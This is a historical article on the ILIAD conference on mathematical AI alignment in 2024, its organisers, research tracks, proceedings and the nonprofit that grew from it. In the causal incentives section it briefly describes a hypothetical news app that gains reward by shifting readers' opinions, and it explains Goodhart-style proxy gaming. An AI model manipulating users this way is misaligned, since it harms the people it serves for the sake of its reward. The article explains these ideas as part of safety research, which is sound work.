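# The founding of Iliad and the first ILIAD conference in 2024

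## Theoretical alignment before 2024 and the people who called the conference

ILIAD was a conference on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It took place from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue with meeting rooms and lodging in Berkeley, California. In *Announcing ILIAD*, a post of 5 June, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited researchers to apply. Announcements of a second and a third conference followed in 2025 and 2026, and a nonprofit called Iliad now runs the series.

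### Theory, experiment and the forums

Alignment is hard partly because nobody writes a goal into a modern AI system directly. Developers train the system on a signal, such as a score for each answer, and the trained system may pursue something that only correlated with a high score during training. Most alignment researchers study systems built with current methods, especially large language models. They mostly run experiments in which they provoke bad behaviour, change the training and measure the result. This is usually called prosaic alignment. Theoretical alignment starts from mathematics and general theory instead. A theorist might ask what it means for a system to have a goal at all, or when a goal learned in one setting would carry over to another.

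One branch of the theoretical work is agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of how agents reason, decide and cooperate. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and mattmacdermott (2023) discussed the state of this branch in a written dialogue some months before they announced ILIAD. Mattmacdermott defended the work by arguing that most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents that pursue goals people don't want them to, that existing formal theories of agency help little in understanding or preventing this, and that better theories look attainable, mainly because so few people have spent time looking for them. Mattmacdermott rightly expected the most disagreement over the last claim, since a lack of effort explains the lack of a better theory only if such a theory exists.

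Before deep learning took over AI, much of the work on alignment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and from two linked online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A good deal of theoretical work still appears first on these forums, and often only there. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a post of 28 April 2025 about the conference's reviewed collection of papers, compares forums of this kind with journals. On a forum, an author can publish at once and get replies within hours or days from whoever takes an interest, but a long, difficult post may never get a careful, expert reader. A journal is slower, but an editor picks a reviewer who knows the subject, has to read the manuscript carefully, and can make the author deal with earlier literature.

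### The gap between the forums and academia

The April 2025 post is also the organisers' fullest statement of what they thought was wrong. Far more alignment and safety research now comes out of machine-learning conferences and AI companies than once came out of the forums. The organisers granted that there are good reasons for this, since capable models guide theory and let researchers test ideas. But they worried that the newer work leans heavily toward near-term concerns and ideas that can be tested by experiment, while conceptual, abstract and long-term work "doesn't have a good home in traditional academic journals and conferences". They added that academics who do such work often discuss it in private, on Twitter or on blogs, because they lack a venue that attracts good criticism.

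Mutual distrust makes this worse. According to the organisers, some academics find alignment research sloppy and say its researchers reinvent the wheel, neglect prior literature, fail to engage their strongest critics and lapse into hubris. Some alignment researchers find academia unacceptably slow, incremental and credentialist, and say academics are reluctant to criticise misleading work in public and unable to drop failed approaches. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these charges but thought they were often aimed at the wrong targets.

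They wrote this almost eight months after the conference, in a post seeking papers and reviewers for a second issue of the Proceedings. Because they were recruiting for a new journal, they had a reason to overstate the need for one. The ILIAD announcement of June 2024 contains nothing about journals or academics' opinion of the forums. The later post is therefore good evidence of what the organisers thought in April 2025, but weaker evidence of why they called the conference.

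The 2023 dialogue shows that complaints about both alignment research and academia were circulating before anyone announced a conference. Mattmacdermott's main question was whether agent foundations should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field. Gietelink Oldenziel complained that young people in alignment were wasting much of their talent on reinventing the wheel, the same charge that the 2025 post attributes to academics. He also gave a "conservative estimate" that 90 to 95 per cent of academic work in science and engineering was predictably irrelevant, statistically massaged or bad in some other way. He gave no source for the figure, which is best read as an expression of his frustration.

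Other events of summer 2024 partly support the organisers' view. The *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) brought together 129 people from universities, industry, government and nonprofits on 21 July, just before a major machine-learning conference. Its subjects were guaranteed safe AI (the attempt to give mathematical assurances about how a system will behave), robustness, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves). Agent foundations was not among them, but guaranteed safe AI involves a good deal of theory.

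Large academic conferences were also opening up to alignment research. AAAI, which runs one of the main general conferences on AI, announced a special track on AI alignment for its meeting of February and March 2025. Full papers were due by 15 August 2024 under the general timetable, two weeks before ILIAD began. Alignment research therefore had a venue, but the organisers' narrower point about abstract and long-term work still holds, because a track at a general conference does not guarantee reviewers who can judge a new definition of agency. The organisers kept to this narrower point when a reader asked what the Proceedings would accept, replying that they generally wished to avoid subjects that good journals already take, such as almost all of interpretability.

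### The organisers

Gietelink Oldenziel came to ILIAD from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies mathematics and the sciences to alignment. The Timaeus launch post of October 2023 lists a core team of three: Jesse Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden for operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel for "Strategy & Outreach". It describes him as a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. Its research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and its funding from a $142,000 grant. Outreach was a serious part of the plan because Timaeus believed that the field was short of senior researchers and that singular learning theory could draw established scientists into it.

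Singular learning theory is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Classical statistics penalises a model's complexity by counting its parameters, with a penalty of roughly (*d*/2) log *n* for a model with *d* parameters and *n* data points. Watanabe's theory replaces *d*/2 with a quantity λ, the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller because directions in which the parameters can move without changing the model's behaviour add little to its effective complexity. A huge network may therefore be simpler than its size suggests. In a forum comment before the conference, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that classical learning theory wrongly predicts that neural networks should overfit (fit the training data too closely and fail on new data), and that singular learning theory is the correct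 way to understand why they do not.

His colleagues were more cautious. In the first Timaeus progress report, in February 2024, they said one of their main uncertainties was whether the theory was useful for deep learning at all. By then they had accurately estimated the learning coefficient in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but these were deep linear networks, a simplified kind that mathematicians can analyse. They had also used the theory to find hidden stages in the training of a language model with 3 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has. The group had acknowledged in its launch post that its approach assumed structure in a network forms in phase transitions, sudden reorganisations like the freezing of water, and that nobody knew how common these were. Four months later the researchers preferred the term "developmental stages", since the changes they found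 were not necessarily fast. Their work is theory that they test on trained networks, so it belongs partly to theoretical alignment and partly to prosaic alignment.

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute founded Sequent Research, a larger nonprofit for theory-led alignment work that has since been renamed Resolution. Its published founding team includes Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet, but not Gietelink Oldenziel.

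Gietelink Oldenziel's forum writing on subjects other than singular learning theory includes a post on how to measure optimisation and an introductory series on information theory as a tool for interpretability. He intended the series to lead up to the work of James Crutchfield, whose framework of computational mechanics was later the basis of one of ILIAD's research tracks. He thinks that mathematical programmes in alignment are neglected, important and perhaps crucial. He also concedes that they may come too late or fail to deliver while prosaic methods succeed, and that if theory does succeed, it will be by engaging with ordinary prosaic work. He wrote this after the conference, in the dispute over an essay by John Wentworth, a speaker at ILIAD, so it is not evidence of what he expected when he issued the invitation. But it is consistent with what he looked for in a recruit in 2023, which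 was someone who cared about alignment itself, believed that experiments alone could not guarantee safety, and accepted that large language models were here to stay.

Ammann, by contrast, trained in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to the Foresight Institute's biographical page *Nora Ammann*. She co-founded Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which supports research on the parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. PIBBSS's *New Executive Team & Board* reports that she led it from 2021 until she left for a post at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. She then joined the PIBBSS board, as did Gietelink Oldenziel. By 2026 she was running ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, describes it as an effort of about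 £60 million to build mathematical tools for verifying software, chips and control systems.

Ammann is listed first on the ILIAD announcement, but neither that post nor the April 2025 one describes what she did. The rest of the organising team is even harder to identify. Gietelink Oldenziel says he helped organise the conference, which implies that others did too. The announcement names a leader for each research track, including Hoogland and Wentworth, but gives them no other role, and leading a track is a smaller job than organising a conference.

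### Where the idea came from

The announcement does not include either organiser's account, and the April 2025 post does not identify who first proposed ILIAD, or when. There is, however, a record of two of the people involved thinking aloud about the problem in late 2023.

In the dialogue on agent foundations, Ammann asked what the others would do for the field with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. Mattmacdermott suggested "Reverse MATS". MATS places newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Reverse MATS would send a junior person who knew the alignment literature to assist an experienced scientist in a field such as information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for connections between that field and alignment. The junior person could also warn the scientist about mistakes already well known on LessWrong.

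Ammann liked the direction but doubted that juniors should be the centre of it. She thought senior people were unlikely to answer an open call, and that to find them "you need some things like workshops, conferences and network". Earlier in the conversation she had given a more philosophical reason for bringing people together. She argued that every scientific approach leaves out some details of the world, and that when the subject is agency, nobody knows beforehand which details are safe to leave out. Researchers with different approaches to the same question can correct one another, but only if they have places to meet.

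Gietelink Oldenziel made a similar argument about funding. He said that real progress comes from small groups that build up narrow expertise over many years, but that these groups look opaque from outside and include plenty of false prophets. A field should therefore bet on a broad range of very specific programmes, as a venture capitalist would. He argued that winning over academics takes ideas more than money, because they must see that the problem is interesting, tractable and open to the particular methods they already have. He also passed on mattmacdermott's suggestion for an introductory course.

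None of the three proposed a conference with several mathematical tracks. Such a conference would provide much of what was wished for in 2023, but that does not show that those wishes led to the 2024 event.

The same caution applies to the meetings that Timaeus and its collaborators had already run. They held a conference on singular learning theory and alignment in Berkeley in June and July 2023, then a four-day workshop with colleagues at the University of Amsterdam that September. A seven-day conference in Oxford in November brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and was followed by a two-day programme on long-term open problems for senior researchers. These events gave Gietelink Oldenziel's group practice in bringing mathematicians and alignment researchers together. However, they covered only singular learning theory and its applications, while ILIAD included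 several other theories, and the Timaeus reports do not present the earlier meetings as preparation for anything larger.

The organisers came closest to explaining why they held a conference in the April 2025 post. They wrote that several fields, such as game theory and cybernetics, got started or sped up thanks to an initial conference and a journal after it, "so we decided to take this route". But they were explaining why they had taken on a proceedings despite several warnings about the labour, so they may not have had these precedents in mind when they first decided to hold a conference.

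## The announced plan: aims, research tracks and participant-led sessions

In the ILIAD announcement of 5 June 2024, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel invited more than 100 researchers to Berkeley to "build strong scientific foundations for AI alignment". They wrote it twelve weeks before the event, so it is good evidence of their intentions but cannot confirm what took place. The planned length is unclear. They called ILIAD a five-day conference but gave its dates as 28 August to 3 September, which is seven days counting both ends. They did not explain the difference, though they may have left out the days of arrival and departure. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) each describe a five-day conference and give dates that span five days.

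The name also puzzled people. One reader pointed out that the capitals made it look like an acronym, and others invented expansions for it, including "Interactively Learning the Ideal Agent Design".

### An ecumenical theme and the search for True Names

The organisers called the theme "ecumenical", yet said the goal was "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment". "Ecumenical" evidently meant that no single school of theory would dominate the event, since they added that participants might be interested in all of the tracks, one or two, or none. John Wentworth, who was to lead one of the tracks, had set out the idea of "True Names" in *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay online by March 2022.

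Wentworth starts from Goodhart's law, the idea that when people optimise hard for a proxy for what they want, it stops being a good proxy. In the story he uses, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it produced and got masses of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel. An AI system that learns from people's labels of good and bad behaviour can have the same problem, because the labellers sometimes mistake bad for good and the learned goal may match the labels only in training. Neither gap matters much while the system is weak, but a powerful system that optimises hard would widen both, as the factory did.

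A True Name, in Wentworth's sense, is a mathematical formulation robust enough to survive that pressure. His example is an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the secret signal and the leaked one is not enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is exactly zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows that the secret was 0. Zero mutual information is a stricter requirement. The two signals meet it only if they are statistically independent, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the leak, however clever the analysis. Wentworth wanted formulations this robust for human values, or at least for something that reliably points to them, and for parts of agency such as goals, optimisation and abstraction.

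A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that no finite set of measurements can confirm zero mutual information in a real device, and that gravity alone makes any two objects affect each other slightly. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not of approximation. If the stand-in never differs from the true value by more than a small amount ε, picking the option that scores best on it loses at most 2ε of true value, because the score can be at most ε too high for the chosen option and ε too low for the best one. The nail count failed because it was far from the true value once the factory had started making tacks.

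That answers the complaint about exactness, but it does not show that human values have any formulation that stays close to the truth everywhere. One success from information theory is weak evidence that they do. Another commenter sensibly suggested looking at a range of examples. Wentworth also conceded that people sometimes find a working technique by chance before they have the theory. One-time-pad encryption, for example, was secure long before anyone could prove it. He worried that without the theory, nobody can tell a lucky success from a failure until it is too late.

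The sentence about True Names was probably not in the original post. It is missing from a copy of the ILIAD announcement made by the Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio with text-to-speech software. In that copy, "If that excites you, do apply!" comes directly after the remark that the theme is ecumenical. The copy also has a different title and description for Wentworth's track. Text-to-speech software does not normally rewrite a post, and both versions read smoothly, so the organisers most likely revised the post after the audio was made, though they left no note of when or why.

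The revision seems to have changed the wording but not the aim. In both versions, the organisers promised scientific foundations, a mathematical focus and an ecumenical theme. The later one adds a grander goal in one track leader's vocabulary, but a specialist in learning theory could have attended ILIAD without believing that alignment has True Names to find. By 2026 the organisers were describing the series more plainly, as "the premier gathering for all things theory and alignment".

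### The five tracks and their leaders

The organisers planned five workshop tracks and listed eleven confirmed speakers, including four of the track leaders, Paul Riechers, Jesse Hoogland, Tom Everitt and Wentworth. The other speakers were James Crutchfield, Daniel Murfet, Adam Shai, Lucius Bushnaq, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Fernando Rosas. Two of the theories would have a senior figure present besides the track leader: Crutchfield for computational mechanics and Murfet for singular learning theory.

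Riechers was to lead the track on computational mechanics, the framework for measuring how a process stores and uses information about its past. A standard example is the Golden Mean Process, a random string of 0s and 1s that never has two 0s in a row. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* uses the process to test a method for analysing crystals, and gives the rule that 0 and 1 are equally likely unless the last symbol was a 0, in which case the next is a 1.

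Anyone predicting this string can forget most of it. The pasts 1101 and 0111 are different, but both end in 1 and so leave the same odds for everything that follows. Computational mechanics groups pasts that give the same predictions into a single causal state. The Golden Mean Process has two of them, which *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) identifies by the last symbol:

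| Causal state | Next symbol | State after that |
|---|---|---|
| A: the past ends in 1 | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | B after a 0, A after a 1 |
| B: the past ends in 0 | 1, with certainty | A |

The process moves from A to B half the time and always returns to A on the next step, so it spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. Storing the current state takes about 0.918 bits on average, the entropy of that split. The next symbol carries two thirds of a bit of surprise on average, because the symbol is uncertain only in A. Memory and randomness are separate quantities. A predictor needs one bit to track its position in the cycle 010101…, even though the string is not random, and it needs no memory for a fair coin, which is as random as possible.

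The organisers wrote only that the framework had "recently found its way into AI safety". Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and causal states describe exactly what an ideal predictor must keep track of, so researchers can look for a matching structure inside a trained network. Ordinary language has no such tidy list of states, though, and the toy example doesn't show how well the method will work in more complex cases.

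Hoogland's track dealt with singular learning theory, which studies the loss landscape, the surface that gives a network's error at every setting of its parameters. Hoogland later told Filan (2024), in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that the core idea is that the geometry of this surface is the key to understanding neural networks. For example, suppose two models with a single parameter *w* both fit the data perfectly at *w* = 0, but the loss rises as *w*² in the first and as *w*⁴ in the second. Although both have one parameter, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. With *n* = 10,000 data points, log *n* is about 9.2, so the complexity penalty λ log *n* is about 4.6 for the first model and 2.3 for the second, and the theory therefore favours the second, which has the flatter minimum.

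With 10,000 data points, a learner can barely tell apart settings whose loss is below about 1/10,000. In the *w*² valley those settings run from −0.01 to 0.01, and in the *w*⁴ valley from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the settings that fit, so the *w*⁴ valley gets roughly ten times the weight. The gap of 2.3 between the two penalties is the natural logarithm of ten.

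Real training, however, is not Bayesian. It adjusts a single setting of the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's error, and Hoogland told Filan that much of the work lay in seeing whether the Bayesian predictions carry over. The group had some encouraging evidence from small two-layer language models. Attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, had higher learning coefficients when they had memorised more short patterns of words. By the end of 2024, months after the invitation, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, which removed a practical worry about the theory.

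Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher whose surname the organisers spelled "Hermann", led the agent foundations track. The organisers described the field as borrowing tools from economics, decision theory, Bayesian epistemology, logic and game theory. Wentworth's essay mentions a typical question: how can an agent model a world bigger than itself? Textbook decision theory gives the agent a probability for every possible state of the world. But a robot with ten bits of memory could not store all these probabilities, even if the world contained only the robot and a light switch. Its memory has 1,024 possible states and the world has 2,048, so the robot cannot represent each state of the world separately, let alone store a probability for each. It has to ignore some differences between states, and the textbook theory offers no guidance on which.

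Questions like this raise doubts about method, since nobody settles them by running an experiment. The essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* defends the method by comparing it with computer science. It argues that nobody could work out the laws of physics by thought alone, but that decades of ordinary life and intensive discussion with other researchers supply enough facts about agents to build a theory on. However, experience of people and animals could be a poor guide to agents produced by training a neural network.

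Causal Incentives is a research group, and Everitt, who works at Google DeepMind, was to lead its track. The group uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent stands to gain. Suppose a news app chooses articles and gets a point for every click. The articles influence the reader's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so arrows in the diagram run from the app's choice through the opinions to its reward. The app can gain by changing the reader's opinions, although nobody asked it to. The designer could instead reward the app for the clicks that a fixed model predicts from the reader's original opinions. The articles might still change the reader's mind, but the app would gain nothing from the change.

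This kind of analysis doesn't require access to the system's internals, which is a large advantage when the system is a neural network. But an arrow missing from the diagram can make a dangerous design look safe. Also, an incentive is only something the system would benefit from, and training may or may not have taught the system to pursue it.

Wentworth's track was titled "How It All Fits Together" and was to cover where the field had come from and where it was going. In the audio copy of the ILIAD announcement, it is called "Everything Else" and described as assorted sessions with details to follow. Under the new title, it became the only track in which the organisers promised to relate the theories to each other. They needed one because their descriptions of the other four tracks do not mention any connection between them, and topics such as the flatness of a minimum and how a robot should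 think about a light switch have no obvious problem in common. The organisers did not list any questions for the track.

### How the participant-led sessions were to work

Alongside the tracks, participants could propose and lead sessions of their own. Meetings of this kind go back to at least 1985, and organisers now usually call them unconferences. Budd, Dinkel and colleagues (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Organizing an Unconference*, start from a familiar complaint about academic meetings, that the most stimulating discussions happen over coffee between the talks. An unconference tries to make the discussions the main event. Details vary, but a typical one goes like this:

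1. The organisers choose a theme, book the rooms and draw up a timetable with many empty slots.
2. At the opening, someone explains the rules and the participants introduce themselves. *Raising the BarCamp*, which describes one version of the format, recommends that each person give a name and three words, with no further explanation.
3. Anyone with a topic proposes it and claims a room and a time on a schedule that everybody can see.
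4. People go to whatever interests them. If a session disappoints, they leave for another, and so vote with their feet.
5. Participants keep shared notes, and at the end they discuss what worked and what should come next.

Some organisers collect the proposals beforehand and sort them into a programme, which Budd and colleagues call a curated unconference. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel did not say which procedure they would follow. An informal unconference had also followed the *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* in July, so the format was not new to alignment.

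The organisers chose the participant-led format because they thought it was the best way to "release the latent creative energies in everyone attending". It also suited the theme, because if nobody knows which theory will matter for alignment, a committee that fixes the whole programme months ahead is likely to leave out something good. Budd and colleagues support part of this reasoning. They recommend the format for exchange among people from different disciplines, especially in small groups, and note that it has also worked for a meeting of 500. But their advice draws on their experience of running or attending such events, and they don't compare the format with ordinary conferences.

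The organisers kept the organised tracks because "freedom can be scary!" They assured anyone terrified of taking charge of their own learning that there would be plenty of sessions to attend. Budd and colleagues observe that fear of speaking and debating in public is common in every academic field, and that facilitators sometimes have to restrain over-confident participants so that others get a turn.

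The participants' different backgrounds were another reason to keep the tracks, although the organisers did not give it. An unconference relies on what its participants already know, and a decision theorist cannot contribute much to a discussion of learning coefficients until somebody has explained what they are. Budd and colleagues think a traditional conference can be better for that kind of formal learning, and they report that a mixture of the two formats can work well.

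### Admission and costs

Tickets were free, which removed one obstacle for students and independent researchers. People who needed help with travel or accommodation could apply for it, but those who lived far from Berkeley had to pay their own fare if they didn't get support. Lighthaven had beds in shared rooms for 60 per cent of the planned 100 participants, so the other 40 would have to stay elsewhere. About 120 people came in the end, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*.

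Applications closed on 30 June, less than four weeks after the announcement. When a reader asked whether applying early would help, the organisers replied in the comments on the ILIAD post that they planned to review applications after the deadline, but advised against waiting. They later told an unsuccessful applicant that they were getting "many more applications than we have spots" and had to make tough choices.

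The organisers gave no numbers, so it is impossible to say how competitive admission was. The excess of applications is also an unreliable measure of demand for theoretical alignment, because a free conference with possible help toward travel will attract some people who would not have paid to come. Having more applicants than places did give the organisers considerable control over an event whose sessions they had largely left to the participants. Whether ILIAD would be ecumenical in practice depended partly on whom they admitted, and they did not publish their criteria.

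## Records made after the event: attendance, the proceedings and the Iliad nonprofit

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, according to Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. The figure is believable because it is consistent with the organisers' plan for 100 or more, and because the two mention it only in passing in a post about peer review, where they had little reason to exaggerate it. But it is a round number, recorded eight months after the event, and they did not say whether it includes speakers, organisers or people who came for only a day.

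There is also a 2024 schedule, which the organisers linked to in *Announcing ILIAD2* and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* to give applicants for the next two conferences a sense of what might happen. The schedule is good evidence of what people offered to talk about, but it would not show how many people attended each session. None of the three posts contains a list of sessions, a recording, a budget or the name of a funder for the 2024 conference, which was free and held in Berkeley.

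### The first Proceedings

The first issue of the Proceedings consists of nine workshop papers. The organisers wrote about it on 28 April 2025, just after releasing it, and thought of it as a trial.

The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two randomly assigned papers. This was a poor choice for a conference built around five quite different theories, although it suits a small venue in other ways, because the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers and nobody has to recruit outsiders. If the submissions had come equally from the five tracks and each had received two reviews, a random reviewer would have come from the paper's own field about one time in five, and 64 per cent of the papers (0.8 × 0.8) would have had no reviewer from their field. The real mix was surely less even, but the organisers confirm that people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

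They listed the delay first among their failures. "We took way too long", they wrote, calling it silly, especially for people who expect very powerful AI soon. They put the delay at more than eight months, a slight overstatement, since the conference had opened exactly eight months earlier. They thought two months should be the maximum. They also lacked experience running a review process, found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard, and found the work onerous because it was not their main priority.

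The organisers also reported two successes. Enough people had submitted papers, which had been their main uncertainty, and they thought the overall quality was good. The submissions matter a good deal, because a proceedings without any would have settled the question of a journal at once. The failures the organisers listed weaken their opinion of the quality. A reviewer who doesn't know a field is a poor judge of work in it, and because the standard was uneven, acceptance meant different things for different papers.

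It is also unclear how selective they were. They mention about 25 submissions when explaining why the editors of such a small publication also end up mentoring its authors, but that number could be for the first issue or the one they expected next. If it was for the first, they published a little over a third of what they received. The post gives no titles or authors for the nine papers, so it doesn't show whether all five tracks produced publishable work or one or two dominated.

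### Changes for the second issue

The organisers reasoned that researchers' time is the scarce resource in academic publishing, and they redesigned the process to waste less of it. The soft deadline for the second issue was 25 June 2025, exactly two months before the second conference opened. The two-month target was tied to the conference because the organisers planned to invite researchers with provisionally accepted papers to give featured talks there.

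To find better-qualified reviewers, they planned to post manuscripts publicly during review and let anyone send the editor an unsolicited review. This borrows from the forums, but the editor would still decide which reviews were constructive enough to use. Reviewers would start out anonymous. After filing a first report, each would see the other reports and the author's replies, and the discussion would stay private so people could be frank.

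The most original change was the reviewer abstract, a summary printed beside the author's own. The organisers would tell reviewers about it when recruiting them, and a reviewer could draft it as the first paragraph of the report. If the paper was accepted, the editor would ask one reviewer to write the final version, drawing on all the reviews. The instruction was to write the abstract that the reviewer would have liked to see before starting on the paper, so that later readers could decide whether to read it. An ordinary journal reveals only that it published the paper and discards most of what the reviewers learned.

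One weakness of the design is that authors must accept the reviewer abstract before it appears. A reviewer who thinks a paper is correct but unimportant may have to say so more gently than readers would like. The organisers let reviewers choose whether to sign, which may help with candour, but authors can still veto the abstract.

The organisers also planned to pay reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an unusually excellent one, with roughly $100 more for writing the reviewer abstract. The editor would judge quality, and a negative review would earn as much as a positive one. At those rates, two $200 reviews for each of 25 submissions would cost about $10,000, which is cheap if it brings reports in on time. The organisers knew that payment can distort motives but thought it worth trying.

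The rules also let authors submit in any format, including Microsoft Word, and publish the same work elsewhere before or after. When a reader asked in the comments whether a taxonomy of definitions of "agent" would be in scope, Riedel replied that the editors would love one. The editors judged a paper by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than what already existed, not by whether it was novel enough to "deserve" publication. This standard is sensible because researchers in the field often use the same word for different things.

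Researchers submitted to the second issue, by then renamed the *Proceedings of ODYSSEY*. A March 2026 copy of the conference's website, kept on Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, links to the submissions. (The wiki's own summary of the site wrongly describes ILIAD as a meeting of defence officials.) The link does not establish how long the reviews took or whether reviewer abstracts worked.

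In April 2025, the organisers said that if all went well they might start an archival journal. In March 2026, Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal as its managing editors. They kept paid reviews and reviewer abstracts, and said they had some experience with the abstracts. They also planned to use language models for tasks such as flagging checkable errors and comparing reviewers' comments with the paper's contents. The advisory board includes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The editors did not mention Iliad in their announcement, but it appears on Gietelink Oldenziel's list of forum posts, and in June 2026 Iliad reported that it was incubating an academic journal, very probably this one.

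### From a conference to an organisation

The ILIAD announcement of June 2024 names no parent body, and there seems to have been none. In August 2026, Iliad's director of education wrote that the organisation started in May 2025. By May 2025, the first conference was eight months past and the organisers had already announced the second. Consistent with this timeline, the organisers gave applicants a Gmail address for questions in 2025 and an address at Iliad's own domain in 2026.

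By September 2025, a draft website for The Iliad Project described it as "a scientific non-profit" that organised the Iliad conferences and other events on alignment theory. The draft was on the personal pages of David Udell, who also posts Iliad's programme announcements on LessWrong, so it was almost certainly an early version of Iliad's own site. In May 2026, in *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, the organisation described itself more broadly as an umbrella for applied mathematics in AI alignment. A month later it listed conferences, a course, a fellowship, an internal research team and the incubation of new research organisations among its activities. It calls itself a nonprofit in these posts but does not give its legal form or place of registration.

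Gietelink Oldenziel is the executive director. The posts list no role for Ammann, whose name came first on the 2024 invitation. Iliad had grown quickly to roughly 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026, when it was fifteen months old. In a recruitment post, the director of education described the effects of this growth. Iliad was "a chaotic place" where priorities, job descriptions and reporting lines kept changing, and it often committed to projects before anyone had a clear plan for them. These admissions are more credible than the enthusiasm around them, because people writing recruitment posts are tempted to make their employer look better than it is.

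### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

The organisers named the second conference ODYSSEY and the third AENEID, moving from Homer to Virgil.

| | ILIAD (2024) | ODYSSEY (2025) | AENEID (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 August to 3 September | 25 to 29 August | 3 to 7 August |
| Planned attendance | 100+ | 100+ | 150 to 200 |
| Programme as announced | Five tracks and participant-led sessions | Participant-led sessions | Participant-led sessions |
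| Papers | Nine, released in April 2025 | Call for papers before the event | No call in the announcement |

The organisers kept much of the 2024 plan in their later announcements. All three announcements describe a mathematically focused conference at Lighthaven, with free tickets, help with travel and accommodation for those who need it, and the chance to lead a session. The later announcements omit the detailed list of tracks and leaders, but the organisers may have kept the tracks, since the website calls ODYSSEY a "multi-track conference". They kept singular learning theory, agent foundations, causal incentives and computational mechanics as topics, and added scalable oversight and safety by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Both additions are closer to what AI companies work on than most of the 2024 programme was.

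The website that Longterm Wiki preserves lists fourteen confirmed attendees for ODYSSEY, six of whom had been among the eleven confirmed speakers in 2024: Riechers, Hoogland, Bushnaq, Shai, Murfet and Wentworth. New names include Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, and the entrepreneur Emmett Shear. Garrabrant and Crutchfield, whom the organisers had announced as confirmed in April, are not on the list.

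The website is weak evidence of what happened at ODYSSEY because much of its text is the April announcement changed to the past tense. The change is incomplete, and one heading still refers to where and when ODYSSEY "is". The statement that it "was a 100+ person conference" may therefore give the actual attendance or only the planned number. The figure of 150 to 200 for AENEID is a target from an announcement made almost four months before the event.

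### The residency, the Intensive and the Fellowship

A five-day conference is too short to turn a mathematician into an alignment researcher. Iliad's first longer programme was a residency run with PIBBSS, which Ammann co-founded. In their call for applications (PIBBSS, 2025), the two organisations offered researchers six weeks in London, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. Each resident would work with a mentor on a mathematical approach to alignment and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help submit the proposal to outside funders to secure funding for another 6 to 24 months of work.

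The residency resembles the "Reverse MATS" idea from the 2023 dialogue, except that the scientists joined alignment mentors instead of taking on a junior assistant.

Iliad replaced the residency with two programmes, announced on 20 February 2026, a week after the residency was due to end. The Iliad Intensive is a taught course, normally four weeks long, for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Its modules cover alignment, learning, interpretability, agency and safety guarantees. About 15 people wrote them, each on a subject they knew well. The Iliad Fellowship supports about three months of research with a mentor and is aimed mostly at people with a doctorate or equivalent experience.

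The first Intensive, in London in April 2026, had about 16 participants. A second in June had about 15, and a three-week version at Lighthaven in August, right after the dates set for AENEID, had about 37. According to Iliad's director of education, applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. The director gave no absolute numbers, and the course was new in April and better advertised afterwards. Even so, demand clearly grew faster than the number of places.

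Hardly any module of the first Intensive existed more than two days before it was taught, and staff on the summer Fellowship decided what they wanted fellows to produce only late in the programme. Participants nonetheless praised the first Intensive warmly, and one called it "life changing", though Iliad chose which testimonials to quote. In *Announcing: Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships*, posted in August, Iliad added three more Fellowship cohorts before the end of the year on the grounds that "timelines are short". It hoped to run two Intensives a month in 2027, one in London and one in the San Francisco Bay Area, if it could find the money and the applicants.

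### Who pays for it

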